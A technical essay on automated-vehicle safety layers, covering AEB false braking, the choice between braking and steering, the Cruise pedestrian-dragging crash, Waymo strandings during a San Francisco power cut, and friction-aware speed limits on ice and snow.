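The Honda reports are more serious. NHTSA had itself received 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Carrier Management (2024) gives totals of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists three crashes that drivers blamed on the system. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand AEB and its limits. Many owners reported that dealers could not reproduce the braking or described it as normal. A CarComplaints page, *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, lists the Insight and Passport case as pending, with no recall yet.

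These are allegations, and NHTSA has not established that false braking caused each crash. But many drivers never report a near miss, so there have probably been more events than complaints.

### What automatic braking has prevented

The same technology prevents far more crashes than these reports suggest it causes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without AEB. Cars that combined AEB with a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often. A later study of systems that detect pedestrians found about a quarter fewer pedestrian crashes, but no clear benefit on unlit roads at night.

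Suppose that one car in 200 without AEB would run into the vehicle ahead each year. If AEB halved that rate, it would prevent 7,500 crashes a year among 3 million cars. Honda's 47 reported crashes occurred over several years. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be much smaller than the number of crashes prevented.

This comparison supports AEB as manufacturers have tuned it, to brake late and on strong evidence, in cars whose drivers handle most hazards first. A safety layer that brakes earlier and more often would make a different trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards, and AEB's crash record cannot show whether that trade-off is a good one. The weak result on unlit roads also shows that a moderate false-alarm rate does not guarantee good detection in every condition.

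### Aircraft and lift doors

Two other machines have opposite designs because the balance of harms differs. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system takes control only at the last moment. Hobbs and colleagues list its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order was critical to getting pilots to accept the system.

A 1995 study tested when an automatic recovery would feel unnecessary to pilots. The pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

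A lift door can reopen at the slightest sign of an obstruction. A false alarm delays people by a few seconds, and they can usually take the stairs if the lift keeps stopping. If trapping someone is 10,000 times as harmful as that delay, the door should reopen whenever the probability of trapping someone exceeds 0.01%.

The aircraft's false alarms are expensive partly because of what pilots do afterwards. During development, one pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. They would then lose its protection in a real emergency. The formula can include this loss:

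C = C₀ + qV

Here C₀ is the immediate harm of a false alarm, q is the probability that it leads someone to switch the system off, and V is the value of the protection lost. If C₀ is 1, q is 10% and V is 50, then C rises from 1 to 6. With H at 500, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 1.2%.

The aircraft can calculate the last safe moment to act quite precisely, because the ground does not move and the aircraft carries a map of it. A car cannot copy this timing directly, because a pedestrian may stop, turn or start running, which makes the last safe moment much less certain. The car therefore needs either a larger margin or an earlier, milder response.

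### Should a safety layer lean towards caution?

The argument for caution is that a death is permanent, while the effects of a needless stop usually are not. This makes H high, which lowers the threshold, but it does not justify unlimited emergency stops. If H were more than 10,000 times C and one candidate in 10,000 were a real hazard, the car should brake for every candidate without examining it. On a busy road, C is not that small because emergency braking can itself injure people. On an empty road or for gentle braking, C is much lower and the argument for caution is far stronger.

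Another reason for caution is that the software may underestimate p, especially for objects it has rarely encountered. The Tempe car did so when it treated the pedestrian as a static object. If the designers know how large the error usually is, they should correct p and leave the threshold unchanged, because adjusting both would correct for the same error twice. If they cannot estimate the error, they can reasonably lower the threshold for unclassified objects instead.

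Critics of cautious systems point to rear-end crashes, lost trust and the number of false alarms when real hazards are rare, and the threshold should account for all three. Frequent false alarms can outweigh the benefit of a safety layer even when each one does little harm. A layer that stops the car too often may also end up protecting nobody, because developers can weaken it even though passengers may not be able to switch it off. Uber, for example, suppressed emergency braking for one second.

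Still, the harm of a false alarm depends heavily on how the car responds. NHTSA received thousands of reports of Teslas slowing unexpectedly and identified no collisions, so not every needless slowdown should be treated as an emergency stop in heavy traffic. The formula therefore supports slowing down early as a precaution, but requiring stronger evidence before braking hard with another vehicle close behind.

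## Choosing the override: slow down, brake, steer or stop

A veto rules out the planned action, but the vehicle still has to do something else, which can also injure people. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed an investigation into the robotaxi company Cruise, reports 7,632 hard-braking events and ten crashes to which Cruise vehicles contributed, or about one crash for every 760 events. Four of the ten crashes involved a vulnerable road user and caused an injury. NHTSA selected the events by measures such as deceleration and did not judge whether the braking was appropriate, so the ratio does not measure how risky a needless stop is. Cruise recalled the software in August 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes the danger as a rear-end collision with someone following closely.

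### What each override needs

The figures below are for a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, in a lane 3.5 m wide. They are measured from the moment the car begins to respond, so a 0.5 s delay before that adds 7 m to the distance travelled. The braking and turning rates are illustrative.

| Override | Time and space | What the car must know | Whom it can endanger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off (1 m/s²) | 5.6 s and 62 m to slow to 30 km/h | That something ahead is doubtful | Hardly anyone |
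| Brake gently (3 m/s²) | 4.6 s and 32 m to stop | The object's distance | An inattentive driver behind |
| Brake hard (6.9 m/s²) | 2.0 s and 14 m to stop | The object's distance, the grip and the gap behind | Close followers and the car's passengers |
| Steer within the lane | 0.8 s and 11 m to move 0.75 m | The lane edges, and the object's width and movement | Cyclists alongside |
| Change lane | 1.7 s and 23 m in an emergency; 3.7 s and 52 m in comfort | That the next lane is free ahead and behind | Anyone in that lane |
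| Pull over | About 7 s and 48 m, braking at 2 m/s² | That the kerbside is free and nobody is beside or under the car | Cyclists, people at the kerb, anyone the car has hit |
| Stop in lane | As for braking, then minutes or longer | Whether this is a safe place to block | Following traffic, emergency crews, passengers |
| Ask a remote person | Seconds to minutes; 14 m for each second at full speed | That somebody will answer in time | Anyone harmed by a wrong answer or a long wait |

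Harder braking is not always safer. In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues consider full braking typically the safest response to a system failure at low speed on a dry city street. They warn that it could cause a crash on a wet road, or on a motorway with a vehicle close behind. Full braking could also leave the car on a railway crossing or in a junction.

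One prototype chooses the braking force before anything fails. About four times a second, software works out how hard the car should brake if all its electronics failed in the next moment, and sets a hydraulic valve to match. If the electronics do fail, the valve stays where it is and stored pressure applies the brakes through it. In one example, a car joining a motorway at 60 km/h has another car close behind, so the software moves the valve from strong to gentle braking.

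### When steering works and braking does not

A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. To steer round an object, it has to move sideways by some distance y. With a constant sideways acceleration a_y, y = ½a_y t², so the move takes t = √(2y/a_y). In that time the car travels forward

v·√(2y/a_y)

The steering distance grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with its square. Steering therefore needs less road once

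v > 2a·√(2y/a_y)

If an object 0.5 m wide is in the middle of the lane, a car 2 m wide must move 1.25 m sideways to miss it, or 1.5 m with a small margin. This example assumes that a is 6.9 m/s² and a_y is 5 m/s².

| Speed | Braking to a stop | Steering, lower bound | Steering and straightening up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 11 m | 15 m |
| 100 km/h | 56 m | 22 m | 30 m |

The formula gives a lower bound because it leaves out the time needed to straighten the car. After moving 1.5 m sideways, the car is still travelling sideways at 3.9 m/s and needs another 1.5 m of width to stop that motion. To be parallel with the road when it reaches the object, it must spend the second half of the move steering back, so the move takes 2√(y/a_y), which is 41% longer. The formula also treats the car as a point and assumes that the steering acts instantly.

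By the lower bound, steering needs less road than braking above 38 km/h. Including straightening raises that threshold to 54 km/h. Swerving therefore gains the car little at city speeds but a lot at 100 km/h. If an object appears 40 m ahead at 100 km/h and the car takes 0.5 s to react, 26 m remain. Under full braking the car would still hit the object at about 73 km/h, whereas a swerve could just clear it.

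A swerve also leaves less grip for braking. Turning and braking share the tyres' limited grip, so a car turning at 5 m/s² on this road can brake at no more than about 4.7 m/s². On a slippery road, the same swerve could make the car slide.

### Evidence that the space alongside is free

On a two-lane road, the swerve takes the car into the oncoming lane. At 50 km/h, the car needs 1.1 s to move over, 0.4 s to pass the object and 1.1 s to return. An oncoming car at the same speed closes the gap at 27.8 m/s, so about 70 m of that lane must be clear.

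An empty list of detected objects is weak evidence that the path is clear. A parked van may hide a cyclist, or a dark vehicle may be beyond the sensors' range. Positive evidence, such as the laser returns that certified control requires, is much better. The car also needs to know which way the object is moving. In Tempe, Uber's software planned to pass the pedestrian on the side she was walking towards.

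Pek and Althoff's order, braking before swerving, is a sensible default. Braking by mistake at least lowers the speed of any collision ahead, whereas swerving by mistake can send the car at nearly full speed into somebody who was in no danger. A car that drives fast enough to need to swerve should check the neighbouring lane continuously, because it won't have time to start checking when an object appears.

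### Planning for two futures at once

A reactive fallback, such as a fail-safe trajectory, leaves the planner in control until a hazard requires a response and then switches to a safe manoeuvre. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with branching plans, which begin with a shared stretch and then continue differently for each possible future.

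The first stretch has to be the same because the car cannot yet tell which future it is in. If u(k, s) is the command at time step k in future s, the plan must satisfy

u(k, s) = u(k, s′) for every k < τ(s, s′)

where τ(s, s′) is the first step at which the car can distinguish future s from future s′. Each branch must also be safe in its own future.

The car at night has an unclassified object 40 m ahead, which could be a plastic bag it can drive past or something solid it must stop for. A reactive fallback lets the car continue at 50 km/h for 1.4 s and then, if the object might still be solid, brakes at 6.9 m/s². A branching plan allows for both possibilities and could start braking at 2 m/s² after the usual 0.5 s delay. If the car decides at 1.4 s that it has to stop, it then needs to brake at only about 4 m/s². If the object is a bag, the car speeds up again and has lost about 0.3 s.

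At the lower speed, the car could instead keep observing until 2.3 s after detection and still stop with full braking, which gives its sensors almost another second to identify the object.

Branching can be less conservative because only the shared stretch has to suit both futures. A planner that had to choose one course for the whole manoeuvre would have to stop even for the bag. A purely reactive planner avoids that but may stop abruptly, and no fallback can help if the hazard appears when a collision is already unavoidable. Zheng and colleagues recommend combining the methods. The branching plan keeps the car out of states where a collision is unavoidable, and every branch has to end where the reactive fallback can keep the car safe indefinitely.

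A branching plan covers only the futures it includes. A tree with branches for a bag and a fixed obstacle doesn't cover a dog that stands up and runs. Zheng and colleagues find that methods for physical hazards often have formal guarantees, while methods for unfamiliar objects and misunderstood scenes rely heavily on testing. An unidentified object belongs to the second group, so the safety layer should keep an upper bound on how far the object could move, whichever branches the tree has.

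### A safe-stop supervisor and its proof

A safe-stop supervisor is software that determines when the car switches from normal driving to a stop. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) describes one built for an experimental electric vehicle at KTH, a Swedish university. If the GPS fails or a path planner finds no path, the supervisor calls a safe-stop planner. If the safe-stop planner fails too, the supervisor triggers emergency braking.

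The safe-stop planner has a library of precomputed stopping trajectories. It selects those that fit the current speed and removes any that would hit an occupied cell in its occupancy grid. From the rest, it picks the one with the lowest penalty, which depends on where and when the vehicle would stop. The penalty is lower for stopping outside the traffic lanes.

The team wrote seven requirements for the supervisor in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One of them is

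always (sensor failure → eventually (safe stop or emergency stop))

A program called a model checker then explored every sequence of states that a model of the system could reach. It took 247 seconds and found no violation of the seven requirements. The team also had it check the claim that the vehicle never reaches its destination, which should be false. The checker disproved the claim in 0.6 seconds, which rules out the possibility that the model met the safety requirements only because it could never finish a trip.

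The proof covers the switching logic. Within the model, a failure always leads to a stop, and emergency braking happens only after the safe-stop planner has failed. This assumes that the other components behave as modelled and that the GPS fault is detectable. The word "eventually" in the requirement quoted above sets no deadline, so a vehicle that took a minute to stop would satisfy it. The team translated the supervisor into the checker's language by hand, which could introduce errors. To look for them, it ran the same scenario in the model, in simulation and on the real vehicle, where a simulated GPS failure led to a stop beside the road.

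The proof also does not guarantee a good place to stop. Krook and colleagues point out that the safe-stop planner may find no suitable trajectory, in which case emergency braking will probably leave the vehicle in an active lane.

Genin, Dietrich and colleagues applied formal verification to the avoidance manoeuvre in *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*. Their controller intervenes only when few remaining actions can guarantee that the vehicle avoids a collision. They report significantly fewer collisions in demanding simulations and also tested a one-fifth-scale vehicle. The verification does not settle what a car should do after it has hit somebody.

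### The Cruise crash: moving after an impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise explained that its software decided whether to pull over or stay still after a collision based on the other people or vehicles involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. The software wrongly classed this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Cruise stated that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

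The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a timeline from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | She enters its lane, 21.5 feet ahead; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, and reaches up to 7.7 mph |
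| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect, while it is still moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip makes the software begin a gradual stop |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The car waited only 0.05 s before it moved again. It did not need to pull over, because it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The software did not recognise this because of a location error, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them. If its wheels had not slipped, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

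The pull-over was meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that, despite its name, this condition need not carry the lowest possible risk. The car had already stopped, and moving again made her injuries worse.

The crash supports a strict rule that after a collision, the car should stay where it is until it has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone who could be underneath. Koopman recommends at least a short wait for remote staff. The rule needs an exception for cars stopped in immediately deadly places, such as a railway crossing or rising floodwater, but the software should require strong evidence of that danger before moving the car.

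Waymo followed this order after one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica. The NTSB found that the car stopped in its lane and that a remote agent called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make them pull over quickly. Events in the same city in December 2025 confirmed that the criticism had a basis.

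### The power cut: stopping and waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes cars standing in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved round them.

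According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws partly on figures that Waymo disclosed, Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve the car.

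One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation where the power cut began. A stopped Waymo held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The SFMTA cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

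Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., but this did not clear the streets at once, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were also blocking each other. Staff might therefore have had to free them in a particular order.

However, none of the stranded-vehicle incidents that NHTSA reviewed in its investigation of Cruise led to a crash or an injury. The agency judged that the risk depends heavily on where the vehicle stops and how visible it is. But crash counts don't include the delays a stranded vehicle can cause, such as a patient waiting 40 minutes for an ambulance.

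The power cut suggests that an override that depends on a person's answer needs a safe default for when no answer comes, and that fleet operators have to plan for every car requesting an answer at once. Waymo is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also removes a check that Waymo had added as a precaution. Waymo's account does not identify which of the 7,000 crossings needed confirmation, so they are weak evidence of how safely the cars would cross without it.

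### When a remote person can help

Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That can be enough when requests are rare and scattered. If all 829 cars in the power cut had each sent one request at the same moment, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 agents would have needed six minutes to answer them all, even with no other work.

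A remote helper also responds too slowly to choose between braking and steering. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels 69 m in that time. Network delay adds to the wait, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that each company decides for itself how much delay is safe. Remote help therefore suits a car that has already stopped or has detected a problem far ahead.

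Remote staff may not be able to move the car either. Waymo's agents advise but do not steer. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team can move a stopped vehicle.

A remote agent's answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus, then sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, the NTSB found. Nobody was hurt. A safer design would act immediately on a remote answer that calls for more caution, but would require support from the car's own sensors before an answer could cancel a veto.

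### Decisions for the unidentified object at night

The car is doing 50 km/h on a dry, unlit two-lane road, and the object lies in the middle of its lane. The response delay is 0.5 s.

| Situation | Override | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Object 40 m ahead, class unknown | Brake at 2 m/s² and keep observing | Costs about 0.3 s if the object is harmless |
| Good evidence within 1.4 s that it is a bag | Return to normal speed | Nothing in the lane needs avoiding |
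| Still unidentified after 1.4 s | Brake at about 4 m/s² and stop short of it | It may be a person, and a driver behind has more time to react than in an emergency stop |
| First detected 20 m ahead; other lane not known to be free | Brake hard and stay in lane | Any impact is at about 13 km/h, while a swerve could hit somebody at almost 50 km/h |
| First detected 20 m ahead and not moving; sensors already show 70 m of the other lane free | Steer round it | The car can just clear it, but could not stop in time |
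| Car has stopped short of the object | Switch on the hazard lights and ask a remote person; if nobody answers, pass at walking pace once the sensors show a clear way round | Waiting indefinitely could block an ambulance |
| Car has hit the object | Stay still and alert remote staff and the emergency services | A person may be under the car |

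## Adjusting the veto for ice and snow

On ice, where the friction coefficient μ may be 0.1, a car doing 50 km/h needs about 105 m to stop with the usual 0.5 s delay, compared with 21 m on a dry road. To stop in time, the car that detected an object 40 m ahead at night would have had to react 65 m earlier, nearly five seconds before its sensors detected the object.

The safety layer therefore has to limit the speed in advance, so that the car can always stop within the stretch of road that its sensors show to be clear. The speed limit for Perception Simplex, which is the stopping-distance equation solved for speed, applies here with μg as the deceleration. For a clear stretch of d metres and a delay of τ seconds, the highest safe speed is

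v = −μgτ + √((μgτ)² + 2μgd)

The table uses d = 40 m and τ = 0.5 s. The friction values for glaze and the firmer snow come from *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022). The values for the slicker snow and polished ice come from an experiment in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* (Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes, 2019).

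| Surface | μ | Distance to stop from 50 km/h | Highest speed with 40 m clear | Impact speed from 50 km/h, object first detected at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.70 | 21 m | 73 km/h | Stops in time |
| Snow, firmer | 0.41 | 31 m | 58 km/h | Stops in time |
| Snow, slicker | 0.25 | 46 m | 46 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Glaze | 0.14 | 77 m | 35 km/h | 36 km/h |
| Polished ice | 0.10 | 105 m | 30 km/h | 41 km/h |

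A general description of the surface, such as "wet or icy", is too imprecise to set the limit. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives friction coefficients from 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt, so the braking distance can vary by a factor of six.

Slopes also affect braking far more on ice. A 5% downhill gradient reduces the available deceleration by about 0.05g, which lengthens the braking distance by about 8% on the dry road but doubles it on ice. On an icy 10% gradient, the car could not stop. Guo (2025), in *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, includes slopes in a similar comparison, and counts a car as inside its operational design domain only while its braking distance is shorter than its detection distance.

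Falling snow can also shorten the clear view. With 20 m of clear road instead of 40 m, the limit on polished ice drops from 30 to 21 km/h.

### Two cars with different grip

Low friction affects the gap between two moving cars differently, because the front car also takes longer to stop. If both cars travel at speed v and the rear car does not accelerate during its response time ρ, the safe-distance rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety becomes

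gap = vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

where b is the rear car's braking deceleration and B is the front car's. If the two are equal, the last two terms cancel. At 50 km/h with a response time of 0.5 s, the cars then need a gap of about 7 m, whether the road is dry or icy.

Now suppose the front car is on a dry patch and brakes at 7 m/s², while the rear car is on ice and manages only 1 m/s². The required gap is

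6.9 + 96.5 − 13.8 = 90 m

A car that kept the 7 m gap would hit the one in front after about 1.5 s, at a closing speed of 33 km/h. Unequal grip is therefore the main danger when following another car in winter. Grip can differ because only one car is still on a shaded stretch or an untreated bridge, or because one has winter tyres and the other has worn summer tyres.

The layer has to assume low friction for its own car and high friction for the car in front, so a single cautious value for the whole road isn't enough. Groß and colleagues point out that underestimating the front car's friction is the dangerous error, because it makes the required gap too small.

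In one simulation, two vehicles drove in a close convoy at 60 to 80 km/h. With a reaction time of 0.1 s, always assuming the highest plausible friction for the front vehicle, 1.1, required an average gap of 14.7 m. Two other methods used an estimate of the front vehicle's friction. The first fell back on 1.1 whenever the estimate was too uncertain, which reduced the gap to 12.6 m. The second used the full probability distribution to choose a value that the true friction was very unlikely to exceed, which reduced the gap to 10.6 m. When the estimate was imprecise, neither method necessarily gave a shorter gap than always assuming 1.1.

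The simulation treated the front car's friction as the only uncertain value. On ice, the rear car's friction matters more. In the 90 m example, raising the front car's deceleration from 7 to 8 m/s² adds less than 2 m to the gap, while lowering the rear car's from 1 to 0.9 m/s² adds almost 11 m.

### One limit for braking and steering

Tyres use the same grip for braking and steering. If a_x is the deceleration and a_y the sideways acceleration, then approximately

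a_x² + a_y² ≤ (μg)²

A car taking a bend with a radius of 200 m at 50 km/h needs a sideways acceleration of 0.96 m/s². On a dry road, that leaves almost all the grip for braking. On ice, the limit for turning and braking combined is 0.98 m/s², which leaves only 0.18 m/s² for braking. If the safety layer brakes hard in the bend, the car will probably slide off its intended path. Slowing to 40 km/h before the bend leaves about 0.76 m/s² for braking, roughly four times as much.

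On ice at 50 km/h, swerving takes less road than stopping, but even a perfect swerve would come slightly too late for an object 40 m ahead. The car needs 34 m to move 1.5 m sideways and straighten up, compared with 98 m to brake to a stop, and the response delay adds 7 m to either. The swerve would also use all the grip, leaving none for braking or for correcting an error in the friction estimate.

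Alsterda and colleagues studied this problem with an automated Volkswagen GTI taking a left turn at 5 m/s. At that speed, the tightest curve a car can follow has a radius of about 10 m on the snow they tested and 25 m on the polished ice. Under an ordinary controller that expected snow, the car followed the centre of the lane onto the ice, slid through the road boundary, and recovered only when it reached snow again. Once the car was on the ice, no manoeuvre could have ensured its safety.

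At every step, the team's own controller calculated one plan for snow and one for ice, both starting with the same steering command. This is a simple branching plan in which the futures differ by friction. The car moved to the outside of the lane, turned in early and drifted only 20 cm beyond the road edge. It made the same detour within the lane when the whole corner was snow, so a false alarm meant taking a slightly wider line. The controller could only steer, and Alsterda and colleagues concede that slowing down may have been the simplest solution.

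*SCRAMPPI* (2026) applies a similar idea to a road with patches of ice. The planner always keeps a route available to a shoulder with known traction, in case the car starts to slip. The paper reports simulations of 25 combinations of road layout and friction. In the trial it shows in detail, the other methods either crashed or could not reach the shoulder after slipping.

### Earlier vetoes need to rely on weaker evidence

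Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, observe that a braking command that prevents a collision in one context may come too late on a snowy road. Ordinary AEB doesn't generally allow for this. According to Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, current systems assume dry-road friction to avoid false positives. The AEB program that Betschinske and Peters ran on traffic recordings starts braking 1.6 s before a predicted impact, which is 22 m away at 50 km/h. On ice, a car braking fully from that point would still hit the obstacle at about 44 km/h.

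The layer could allow for ice by braking earlier, but it would then have to brake for people walking along both pavements. At 50 km/h on ice, it has to decide to brake 105 m before the object, when the car is 7.6 s away. An unidentified object that can move at up to 2 m/s could travel 15 m in that time, compared with 3 m in the time left when braking on a dry road must begin.

The evidence is also poorer at that distance. An object returns about 4% as many lidar points at 105 m as at 21 m. Vassilev and colleagues tested five camera-based models on stop signs, mainly in simulation, and found that bad conditions affected detection more at longer distances. Fog and low sun had the greatest effect.

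Slowing down reduces both problems. At 20 km/h on ice, the car needs 18.5 m to stop, so it can wait to decide until it is 3.3 s from the object. The object could move less than 7 m in that time. Slowing gently also requires less evidence than braking hard.

Waiting for one more sensor scan raises the impact speed less on ice than on a dry road, provided the car detects the object early enough. If a car at 50 km/h brakes 0.1 s too late to stop in time, it hits a stationary object at about 16 km/h on a dry road but at only about 6 km/h on ice. Detection range is a greater constraint on ice than reaction time.

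### Estimating friction from the wheels

The most direct measurement of μ uses wheel slip, the difference between the speed of the tyre's surface and the speed of the car. Braking slows the tyre's surface slightly relative to the car, and this slip grows with the braking force until the tyre reaches its maximum force and begins to slide. Dividing that maximum force by the load on the tyre gives μ.

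A car cruising at a steady speed uses very little of its grip, so its wheels behave almost the same on ice and on asphalt. Braking without sliding shows only the minimum value of the friction coefficient, μ. Slowing at 1 m/s² shows that μ is at least about 0.1, but showing that it is at least 0.3 requires braking at about 3 m/s², which could surprise a driver behind. This estimate also applies only to the road under the tyres. Using it for the road ahead requires the assumption, described in *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning at the Limits of Handling* (2020), that traction stays the same for a short distance.

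Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, estimates tyre-road friction after the drive. The method reconstructs the tyre forces from ordinary onboard sensors, keeps only the moments of high slip, and fits a continuous friction curve along the route. Its mean error in the friction coefficient was 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the best of eight methods that ran during the drive. The test was a simulation on a flat road with deliberately aggressive driving. Ojala expects worse results from normal driving because the tyres reach their limit less often.

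If the friction coefficient μ on ice is 0.10 but the estimate is 0.15, the calculated stopping distance from 50 km/h is 33 m too short. On a dry road, overestimating μ by the same amount makes it only 1 m too short. The error on a route's most slippery sections is therefore more informative than the average error over the whole route.

Other recent results come from easier tests. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) reports friction estimates within 5–10% of direct measurements, but for a one-tenth-scale car on surfaces such as tile and cardboard. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that feeds updated friction values to the planner so that it can replan during the drive, but the method was tested only in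 simulation.

Hariharan and colleagues tried to detect slippery roads while a car was cruising. They trained software to find patterns in signals such as wheel speed and acceleration, using about 10 hours of data from snow and ice and 20 hours from dry or damp roads. Their better model recognised 92% of the slippery samples and 98% of the others. If one sample in 100 came from a slippery road, only about a third of its warnings would be correct, although a false warning might do no more than slow the car slightly.

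The real accuracy may be lower. Consecutive samples overlapped, so nearly identical data could appear in both training and test sets. The researchers also left out wet roads, slush and transitions between surfaces, and their model cannot distinguish snow from ice. They expect a detection delay of around 3 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 m, which could be the full length of an icy bridge.

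### Looking further ahead

Cameras can judge the road surface before the car reaches it. *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control* (Svensson and Törngren, 2021) assumes a camera that sees 50 m ahead and classifies the road as dry, wet, or covered in snow or ice. The snow-or-ice class covers friction values from 0.1 to 0.4, so with 40 m of clear road the speed limits range from 30 to 57 km/h.

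Newer camera methods estimate friction as a number instead of assigning the road to a class. The model in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation* (2023) also gives a range for each estimate, which a safety layer can use directly. In *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features* (2024), Ojala and Alamikkotervo trained a model on images from Finnish roadside cameras, paired with readings from optical friction sensors. It predicted those readings better than earlier methods. But an optical sensor infers friction from the road surface and cannot measure the grip of a particular car's tyres.

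Road-weather stations can warn a car much earlier. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) uses Finnish public data that include friction and road-surface temperature. Surface temperature is more useful than air temperature because a bridge can freeze while the air a few metres up is still above 0 °C. A forecast gives more time to prepare, but it usually covers an area and cannot show which hundred metres will be icy.

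Reports from other vehicles can be more precise. If one car measures low friction while braking at a junction, the next can approach more slowly. A report of good grip is weaker evidence, because water may have frozen since or the reporting car may have had better tyres. So the safety layer should accept a warning quickly but require recent evidence of good grip before it raises a speed limit.

### Why the layer uses a cautious lower bound

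If the layer overestimates friction, it may approve a manoeuvre that the tyres cannot perform. Svensson and Törngren therefore combine the camera and wheel-slip estimates into a range and use its lower bound. A camera estimate of 0.25 ± 0.15 gives a lower bound of 0.10. If a wheel-slip measurement narrows the range to, say, 0.22 ± 0.025, the lower bound rises to about 0.20 and the speed limit for 40 m of clear road rises from 30 to 41 km/h.

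They treat the range as a 95% interval, so the true friction would be below the lower bound about one time in 40. That is a frequent error for a limit meant to prevent serious crashes. Groß and colleagues accepted a probability of at most one in 100,000 in their convoy, but such small probabilities depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

Svensson and Törngren simulated two situations to show what happens when a vehicle overestimates or underestimates friction. In the first, a heavy truck approached a 90-degree turn at 12 m/s, where the friction coefficient μ fell from 0.8 to 0.4. With the wheel-slip estimate alone, the friction estimate was still too high when the truck entered the turn, and the truck slid into the opposite lane. With the camera's warning, it slowed and stayed on its planned path.

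In the second simulation, an obstacle appeared 20 m ahead of the truck, which was travelling at 20 m/s on a road with μ = 1.0. When the planner used only the camera's lower bound for a dry road, 0.6, it found no way round, and the truck hit the obstacle at about 17.5 m/s. With the combined estimate, the truck cleared the obstacle by about half a metre. Both simulations used the worst errors considered and imitated the output of friction estimators instead of running real ones. Still, they show that a cautious friction estimate can cause a crash when the planner also uses it to limit an emergency manoeuvre.

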